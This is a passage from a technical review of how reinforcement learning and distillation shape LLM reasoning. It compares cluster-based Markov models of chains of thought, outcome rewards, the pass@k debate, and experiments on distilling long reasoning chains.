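The most obvious difference between the two results is that Kim and colleagues reward a step for leaving a cluster, whether or not it helps, while Bu and colleagues reward a whole chain for reaching a correct answer. Rewarding correct answers doesn't erase rare steps in general, but it does in Bu and colleagues' model because they assume that likely chains are also the ones most often correct.

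Suppose the hard step still has a probability of 0.1 but is now correct for 90% of questions, and the easy step is correct for 10%. The expected reward before choosing is 0.18. The hard step therefore has an advantage of 0.72 and the easy step has an advantage of −0.08, so the same training makes the hard step dominant. With two options, training on outcome rewards strengthens the one that is correct more often, however rarely the base model takes it.

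The proportionality assumption would be reasonable if pretraining text always showed the right method and the model couldn't tell the questions apart. The model would then learn to use each method as often as that method is right. But people may also use a method often because it is familiar. For example, expanding √(a − √(a + x)) = x into a fourth-degree equation is natural but unproductive.

In the ring, the assumption fails completely because no run can reach cluster 4 without three hard steps. With a limit of 10,000 steps, 8% of runs succeed, and all of them cross the same three links. An outcome reward would strengthen these links and weaken the link from cluster 4 back to cluster 1, whereas the reward of Kim and colleagues strengthens all four.

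An outcome reward would also favour the easy steps that lead to an exit state. If every state in a cluster led straight to the exit state, the mean dwell time would fall from 10,000 steps to about 1,000, with ε still at 0.001. Outcome rewards can therefore reduce the factor of M, which the intrinsic reward does not change.

As in search, the first successes are hard to get, whereas the intrinsic reward requires only one exit at a time. In the ring, a group of 16 runs has about a 0.25% chance of including a success with 1,000 steps per run, and a 74% chance with 10,000. If every run in a group fails, none is better than the group's average, so the group provides no training signal.

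Bu and colleagues' result also depends on a model whose next step is determined only by the current state, with all questions of one task starting from the same state. The model therefore can't use one method for 3.9 > 3.11 and another for 0.8 + 3.1 > 2.11 + 1.0. A real language model receives the question itself. If it can distinguish the questions that need the rare method, training can strengthen that method for those questions and the common method for the others. The theorem applies to real models only to the extent that they can't make this distinction. The same is true of the result on reward models, since a real reward model usually receives the question too.

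### Training as freezing

Hu and colleagues also trace the loss of rare paths to sharing, here between different problems. Their simplest model, CoNet, is a random graph of 800 states, each with 40 outgoing steps. It contains no neural network, and training adjusts the step probabilities themselves. CoNet trains on 128 question-answer pairs at once, and a run earns a reward if it reaches its answer within 20 steps.

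When routes for two problems pass through the same state and need the same next step, training on either problem strengthens that step, and the routes merge. If they need different next steps, the step with a small initial lead gets more reward, grows faster and eventually displaces the other. Hu and colleagues call this *frustration*, a term from physics for a system that can't satisfy all its constraints at once. The model first learns to solve the problem that needs the displaced step, then forgets how.

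The CoNet paper compares the whole process to the freezing of a supercooled liquid. After 20 training steps, CoNet has many short, separate routes, like the first small crystals. By step 50, one large group is absorbing the others, and by step 800 the routes form a single *inverse tree*, in which many paths lead into each junction and one leads out.

States have a single way out partly because Hu and colleagues draw only steps with a probability above 0.95, and no state can have two of those. But the threshold doesn't guarantee that the separate routes will join into one tree, so this part of the result is informative.

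Three systems show similar training curves: CoNet, the small sliding-puzzle transformer and a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. In each, the reward rises quickly and then slowly, while correct answers first get shorter and then longer. Hu and colleagues attribute the later lengthening to the tree's lack of shortcuts, which means that solving a newly added problem requires a long route through existing junctions. A simpler explanation for the language model is that it solves the harder problems later, and these need longer answers. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that the curves take other shapes with different starting points or numbers of problems, so the similarity is only moderate evidence for a common mechanism.

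The 1.5-billion-parameter model also learned to solve some problems and later forgot how. Hu and colleagues could trace such losses to specific shared states in CoNet, but in the language model they could observe only the accuracy on each problem. Steps in CoNet, as in Bu and colleagues' tree, depend on the current state and not on the problem, so some competition between problems is inevitable. A language model has the problem in its context, so it might avoid this competition.

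### The timing of a supervised phase

If competition removes useful routes, strengthening them before they disappear might help. Hu and colleagues tested this with *Annealed-RLVR*, which interrupts reinforcement learning with a brief phase of supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce given solutions. The interruption comes when the reward starts to rise more slowly and answers begin to lengthen, because competition should be strongest then. The name refers to annealing, in which reheating a material lets it escape a poor arrangement before it cools again.

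For the language model, this moment came at about step 100 of 1,700. The solutions were 3,933 of the model's own correct answers to problems it solved less than 10% of the time. Afterwards, the model did better than one trained without this phase, on the training problems and on two other sets of mathematics problems. The gap was small for a single attempt and grew with the number of attempts, up to the maximum of 64, as one would expect if the phase preserved rare routes.

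In CoNet, the phase raises each unlikely step in a successful route to a probability of 0.1. This closely resembles what Kim and colleagues do with PPO-Clip, except that the steps come from runs that reached the right answer. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rose sharply, while single-attempt accuracy dipped temporarily.

A supervised phase at step 400 had the opposite effect. The language model's reward fell abruptly, and further reinforcement learning brought it back only to its earlier level. Hu and colleagues explain that by then most routes run through a few junctions, so changing the probabilities there disrupts the model's reasoning on many problems at once.

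They conclude that timing alone made the difference, since the data and the amount of training were the same. But according to their appendix, the late phase used different data (798 solutions chosen by another procedure) and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁵. In CoNet, the late intervention raised unlikely steps to 0.5 instead of 0.1. Timing may well matter, but these experiments can't isolate its effect because they changed several things together.

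### Does training extend the base model's reach?

A major dispute in 2025 was whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or only makes existing solutions more frequent. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models, giving each many attempts per problem. The table shows the results, as percentages, for Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on olympiad-level problems.

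| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training more than quadrupled pass@1 on the training problems, while pass@256 slowly fell. In other model families, and on programming and visual problems, trained models also did better than base models with few attempts and worse with many. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 at least once in 1,024 attempts. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

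Lucky guesses could explain some of the base model's successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems whose answers the model could guess, then read its reasoning on the hardest remaining ones. The base model produced at least one correct chain of thought for five of the six problems they could judge. Programming tasks, where guessing is nearly impossible, showed the same pattern.

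The narrowing does not always appear early in training. After 150 steps, three of six training algorithms matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the test problems. Pass@256 clearly declined with longer training, as expected from the accounts of Bu and Hu and their colleagues. Contrary to Bu and colleagues' account, however, adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but gave a much lower pass@128 than training without it. The penalty may have been too weak to provide the protection their theorem describes, but that wouldn't explain why it lowered pass@128.

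The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. In Kim and colleagues' model, PPO-Clip only multiplies probabilities that are already positive, so it never creates a link. In a strict sense, the trained model can do nothing the base model couldn't. But if a correct chain has a probability of 1 in 10,000, pass@256 is 2.5%, and raising the probability to 1% would lift it to 92%. Strengthening hard steps should therefore look like new ability on this measure. The results of Yue and colleagues suggest that ordinary outcome rewards do little to strengthen such steps, perhaps because training rarely samples the correct chains that depend on them.

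A reply from June 2026 supports this explanation. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that GRPO gives attempt i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

where r_i is the attempt's reward and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its group. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are 0, so the problems beyond a model's reach contribute nothing to its training.

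Their method first uses 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of what the model can solve. It then fine-tunes the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems. Ten of these took the model little more than 32 attempts to solve, and the other ten lay just beyond the edge. Training then continues with GRPO. They repeated this cycle three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

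Cai and colleagues therefore show that training that includes reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but the teacher's solutions supplied outside information. Their results for ordinary reinforcement learning agree with those of Yue and colleagues. They also mention studies with more optimistic conclusions, some of which assess the reasoning as well as the answer, while others train for longer under careful control.

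Hu and colleagues cite measurements in which about 80% of tokens had an uncertainty below 0.5 nats, roughly that of a choice between two options with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Reinforcement learning hardly changed these tokens, and training only on the other 20% gave the same improvement as training on all tokens.

Hu and colleagues interpret the uncertain tokens as the points that connect routine pieces of reasoning, which fits the picture of easy steps and decisive ones. But when a step has a probability of 0.001 and one alternative is nearly certain, the uncertainty is only 0.008 nats, so the step would fall among the low-uncertainty 80%. The finding suggests that training mainly changes choices between already plausible continuations. It gives much less support to the idea that training strengthens very rare steps.

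### Exploring hidden transitions: CTRLS

*CTRLS* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) is an applied method that directly trains the movements between groups of thoughts. It leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adds a small component that tracks and steers the reasoning. The method summarises the hidden representations of each step, sorts the summaries into groups, and describes the current state by how strongly it belongs to each group. A transition model predicts the next state from the current one, and another small network uses that prediction to adjust the representations from which the language model writes its next step.

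The added components first learn from existing chains of thought. Reinforcement learning then adjusts only the transition model, with a reward for correct final answers. To encourage exploration, Wu and colleagues mix random transitions into the model's own and add a bonus for varied choices.

The CTRLS experiments used two models with 3 billion parameters and problems from school and competition mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, they compared CTRLS with ordinary sampling at 20 attempts per problem, across 24 combinations of model, task, temperature and exploration rate. The paper reports that CTRLS scored higher in every setting, but its table shows 12 higher scores, six equal ones and six lower ones. All the scores are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests only 40 problems per test, so a difference of a few points means little. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@20 by at most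 2.2 percentage points over the base models. The bonus for variety helped one model slightly and made the other slightly worse.

Random transitions do not target hard steps. If a run in the ring jumped to a random state on 10% of its steps, it would leave its cluster with a probability of about 7.5% per step, because 30 of the 40 states are outside that cluster. The run would leave far sooner than if it waited for a link, but almost none of these jumps would follow a link that exists in the graph. Kim and colleagues avoid this by searching for the links before strengthening them, while CTRLS relies on the reward to separate useful jumps from useless ones.

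## Distillation: keeping only the moves between clusters

After reinforcement learning, a model leaves each cluster sooner but still has to write out every easy step. Kim and colleagues also propose training a smaller model that skips the easy steps. Its states are whole clusters, and it learns only how the large model moves from one to another.

### The meta-chain

The theory behind this is the meta-chain, a Markov chain with one state per cluster. The probability of moving from cluster C_k to a different cluster C_ℓ is

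q*(C_ℓ|C_k) = Σ μ_k(x)² · P(from x, reach C_ℓ before returning to x)

where the sum runs over all states x in C_k. The remaining probability is that of staying in C_k.

μ_k(x) is the share of time the process would spend at x if it could never leave the cluster. It appears twice because it does two jobs. The process is at x on only a share μ_k(x) of its steps in the cluster, so the first factor turns a chance per visit to x into a chance per step. The second is a weight for averaging over the cluster's states. The averaging changes little, because Kim and colleagues prove that the chance per step is nearly the same for every x.

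In the ring of clusters with ε = 0.001, μ_k(x) is 0.1 for all ten states. A process that starts at any state of cluster 1 has a probability of about 0.001 of reaching cluster 2 before it returns to that state. The sum is therefore about 10 × 0.1² × 0.001 = 0.0001, which is ε/M.

The result for cluster 3 is the same, although no link joins clusters 1 and 3. Once the process leaves cluster 1, it must pass through clusters 2, 3 and 4 before it can return, so it reaches all three with the same probability. All 12 entries between different clusters are about 0.0001, but the ring has only four links, so the meta-chain doesn't show which clusters the hard steps connect.

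The meta-chain describes how likely the process is to reach another cluster before it returns to its starting point, and the distilled model has to reproduce these probabilities. The meta-chain does not accurately describe when the process leaves a cluster or where it goes next. If run as a process, it would leave cluster 1 after about 3,300 steps instead of 10,000, and it would go from cluster 2 back to cluster 1 as often as on to cluster 3. It is nearly reversible even when every link runs one way, because any long run alternates between trips from x to y and trips from y to x.

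### The distillation algorithm

The algorithm has four stages:

1. Pick a state at random as the representative of its cluster. Run the base model from there for on the order of M(log M)² steps, and label every state it visits with that representative. Repeat from unlabelled states until none remain.
2. Run the base model for a long time and record one pair per step. At an ordinary state, record that the process stayed in its cluster. At a representative, record which representative it reaches next.
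3. Train a table of K × K adjustable numbers on these pairs, in the same way as in pretraining, and set entries far below ε/M to zero.
4. Rescale time by multiplying the odds of every move between clusters by a factor of order M/ε.

The first stage can mislabel some states if a walk leaves its cluster while labelling. With 100 steps per walk, this mislabelling would occur in up to about 4% of attempts on the ring.

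For the second stage, suppose the representative of each cluster in the ring is the state where the link from the previous cluster arrives. In 10,000 steps within cluster 1, the process visits the representative about 1,000 times. After 999 of these visits it returns there, and after one it reaches the representative of cluster 2. The records therefore contain 9,999 stays and one move, and the trained table gives the move a probability of 0.0001. The entries for clusters 3 and 4 are zero, so this table, unlike the meta-chain, shows where the links are.

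Kim and colleagues prove that, as M grows, the distilled chain's probability of reaching another cluster before returning to the starting one approaches the meta-chain's entry for those two clusters. Staying in the starting cluster for a step counts as returning. In the ring, the distilled chain moves from cluster 1 to cluster 2 with probability 0.0001 and then always reaches cluster 3 before it returns to cluster 1. This matches the meta-chain's entry of 0.0001 for clusters 1 and 3. The result holds for any choice of representatives, although the one-step probabilities can depend on that choice.

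Rescaling by a factor of 10,000 then makes moving to another cluster about as likely as staying in the ring, so the distilled model spends an average of two steps in each cluster. In general, every move along an existing link has a probability that doesn't shrink with ε or M, and the expected time to reach any cluster is at most of order K.

| | Base model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| States in the ring | 40 | 4 |
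| Entries in the table | 1,600 | 16 |
| Order of training steps, without logarithms | KM²/ε² | M²/ε² |
| Mean time from cluster 1 to 4, ε = 0.001 | 30,000 steps | 6 steps |
| Mean time from cluster 1 to 4, ε = 0.01 | 3,000 steps | 6 steps |

The last two rows look more impressive than they are. The distilled model's time doesn't depend on ε because the 1/ε in the rescaling factor cancels it. Each of its steps is also a jump between ideas, whereas a base model step is a line of reasoning.

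The training times exclude the time needed to collect data, which Kim and colleagues assume is unlimited. In the ring at ε = 0.001, the base model crosses each link about once in 40,000 steps. Estimating this rate to within about 10% takes around 100 crossings, or 4 million steps. If reinforcement learning had first raised ε to 0.01, about 400,000 steps would be enough.

Search already produces a list of the hard steps that link clusters, and a random walk over that list will find a path between any two clusters. If only the links matter, this is enough and takes less compute than distillation. Distillation adds how often the large model takes each link relative to the others, which is useful only if the large model's preferences are good.

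### An outline without the working

The distilled model returns a sequence of clusters. For the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x, it might return "expand, treat as a quadratic in *a*, discard the impossible root". The model can't do the algebra, so Kim and colleagues suggest that a weaker reasoner, such as the base model, could fill in the steps within each cluster.

That second model needs more than the outline. If it kept its own probabilities, it would still take 10,000 steps to cross the link from cluster 1 of the ring to cluster 2. At most one hard step leads from any cluster to any other, so the outline and the search's list together identify every link on the route. A model that took each link as soon as it reached the exit state would get to the answer in a little over 40 steps.

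The outline is enough to answer some questions. In the logic task, for example, easy steps don't change the running value, so the links alone determine the result.

But like the lookup table from search, the distilled table covers only one graph, so the outline for one equation would not help with another.

### One arrival point per cluster

The result on the distilled model's speed also needs Assumption 5. All hard steps into a cluster must arrive at the same state, which serves as the representative. That state must also have a route to each exit state, and the route's probability must not shrink as the clusters grow.

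Taken literally, the first part is implausible for mathematics. A solver who has expanded the equation may start the quadratic approach by writing its discriminant, (2x + 1)². Another who substitutes y = √(a + x) finds y = x + 1 and gets a = x² + x + 1 directly. Under the assumption, both would have to enter the new cluster with the same expression.

Assumption 5 prevents the records from skipping a cluster. If the representative of cluster 2 were some other ordinary state, the process could enter the cluster and leave for cluster 3 without visiting the representative, producing a false record of a move from 1 to 3. In the ring at ε = 0.001, this would happen in about one crossing in 1,000. The false entry would be about 0.0000001, and the third stage would set it to zero. Fast mixing therefore prevents most skips even without Assumption 5, so a moderate violation of the assumption should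 do little harm.

The second part seems stronger than necessary. If the ring's clusters had 1,000 states, no single route to the exit state would have a probability much above 0.001. Half the time, the process would still reach the exit before returning to the representative, because it could take so many routes. The distilled table would be just as accurate.

The algorithm also doesn't match the theorem, because it picks representatives at random and the theorem requires the arrival states. Running the search first would fix this, since every recorded hard step ends at an arrival state.

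### What developers call distillation

In practice, the student learns to write whole chains of thought, including the easy steps, false starts and checks. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that needs more compute usually explores and verifies, and one that needs less imitates its good solutions. In long-to-short distillation, a teacher that reasons at length is used to train the student to give short answers. This is closer to what Kim and colleagues describe, but the student still has to do all the working itself.

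In early 2025, DeepSeek-AI made the best-known comparison of distillation with direct reinforcement learning. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning and another on R1's chains of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the distilled copy did better on every benchmark. It scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0% for the other copy, and 57.2% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, compared with 40.2%. The scores were closer on the easier MATH-500, at 94.3% and 91.6%.

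The theory predicts this result, since the student gets the results of a search without doing the search itself. But so does any account in which a stronger teacher provides better examples, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1. DeepSeek-AI also cautioned that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the theory, because a distilled table can't contain a link that the teacher never took.

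The comparison is still unresolved for newer methods. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own attempts and learns from the teacher's assessment of them.

### Structure or content

If the moves between ideas are what matters, a student model should be harmed less by errors within steps than by steps in the wrong order. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,618 correct chains of thought from the reasoning model QwQ, then repeated the training with damaged versions of those chains. They divided the chains into steps at points of backtracking, self-checking or other changes of course. The table gives the average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

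| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct chains | 66.3% |
| Chains with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written-up solution | 49.5% |

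The paper gives 56.7% for the original model, but the model's four scores average 54.2%. Small differences in the table mean little. For example, removing a fifth of words such as "wait" gave a lower score (62.3%) than removing all of them.

The difference between the effects of wrong digits and shuffled steps is too large to be noise, and it fits the theory well. Wrong digits spoil the easy steps but leave the sequence of ideas intact, while shuffling destroys it. Over 92% of responses from models trained on shuffled steps began with a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider.

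The last row is harder to reconcile with the theory. A written-up solution contains the necessary hard steps without the circling, so it resembles a successful path through the meta-chain. Yet training on such solutions made the model worse. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that a student needs examples of errors and dead ends and how to recover from them. The distilled model of Kim and colleagues does not need such examples, because every step in their graph is valid and the process can always return.

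Two further results suggest that the student already had most of what it needed. Updating fewer than 5% of its parameters worked about as well as updating all of them. On olympiad problems, a student trained on 17,000 of R1's chains did about as well as the same model did before distillation when a perfect checker picked the best of 2 to 16 answers. Distillation in this case seems to have made steps the student could already take more common, much as PPO-Clip does in the theory, instead of building a new table from nothing.

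### Full or shortened chains

The theory supports cutting out the easy steps, but experimental results are mixed on whether training on shorter text works better. In the same study, training on short solutions from a public dataset lowered average accuracy to 43.8%. But *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that much smaller students, with up to 3 billion parameters, did not consistently benefit from long chains and did better with shorter, simpler ones. A mixture of long and short examples worked better than either alone.

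Small students can also pick up the form of long reasoning without its substance. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes distilled models that repeat themselves and reconsider so often that they never give an answer. According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), later work found that even a small amount of long reasoning data can sharply degrade small students, and that the strongest teacher isn't always the best.

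The theory can't explain why the size of the student matters so much. Its distilled model needs K² numbers and learns them perfectly. A real small model may fail because it can't carry out the easy steps reliably, but in the theory another model carries out those steps.

How the text is shortened also matters. When Li, Cao and colleagues deleted only some of the steps, they chose them at random, so they would have been as likely to remove hard steps as easy ones. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) instead keeps the "trunk", the shortest complete line of reasoning to the right answer, and cuts redundant paths. This made distillation more efficient, and the variety of approaches within the trunk proved important. Of the results on shortened chains, this one is the most favourable to the theory.

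### Copying the pattern of moves

*The Molecular Structure of Thought* (Chen, Du et al., 2026) comes closest to distilling a transition table. It compares a long chain of thought to a molecule held together by three kinds of bond. Deep reasoning joins neighbouring steps tightly, like a covalent bond. Self-reflection ties a late step back to an earlier one, like a hydrogen bond. Self-exploration links distant groups of thoughts weakly, like a van der Waals force.

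The picture of dense groups joined by weak bridges resembles the metastable one, and some measurements support it. Chen and colleagues used t-SNE to map reasoning steps into three dimensions by meaning. About 73% of steps after deep reasoning stayed within a distance of 3, while separate groups were generally more than 5.6 apart. Exploration steps covered an average of 5.3. But t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods much better than long distances. A long jump also isn't necessarily rare, and they report no dwell times.

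MOLE-SYN sorts reasoning steps into four kinds, the three bonds and a category for routine work, and estimates how often strong reasoning models go from one kind to another. These estimates form a four-by-four table. A random walk on the table chooses the kind of each new step, and an ordinary model without reasoning training writes the step. A student model then trains on the resulting text rather than on the strong models' own chains.

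| Training data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average over six benchmarks | 2025 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 1.0% |
| Ordinary Qwen model's solutions | 27.8% | 1.0% |
| MOLE-SYN, table from QwQ | 32.3% | 1.7% |
| MOLE-SYN, table from OpenAI's open-weight model | 32.4% | 1.0% |
| QwQ's own chains | 35.7% | 8.3% |
| Chains from OpenAI's open-weight model | 39.3% | 7.7% |

The pattern of moves alone produced about two thirds of the gain from full chains when QwQ was the teacher, and half when OpenAI's model was. It hardly helped on the 2025 AIME. The two teachers' tables of moves worked equally well, although the gains from their full chains differed by 3.5 points. The table seems to capture what strong models have in common, but not what makes one a better teacher.

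This table differs from the meta-chain because its states are kinds of behaviour, which are the same for every problem, while Kim and colleagues' clusters are particular ideas. A student can learn from the table when to look for a new approach, but not which one to try. One would expect the weak result on the AIME if hard problems depend on the choice of approach.

Chen and colleagues also trained student models on summaries of long chains, which should keep the main ideas and drop the routine steps. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 39.6% to 37.2% with summaries of the OpenAI model's chains and to 36.8% with summaries of QwQ's. Most of the drop came from OlympiadBench, one of the six benchmarks. The figures for a Llama model are identical to those in another table in the paper, which is presumably a mistake. Chen and colleagues see summaries as a way for developers to keep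 others from copying their models' reasoning.

None of these experiments tests the distillation that Kim and colleagues analyse, because each student writes the whole solution itself. A direct test would train a small model on sequences of ideas and give its outlines to a second model to complete. A possible starting point is *Global CoT Analysis*, which splits 1,000 chains of thought for a single prompt into fragments and groups similar ones, so that each chain becomes a path through a graph of groups. The groups are based on similar meaning, so a test would first have to check that the model moves easily within them and rarely between them. A table built from one prompt would also cover only that problem.
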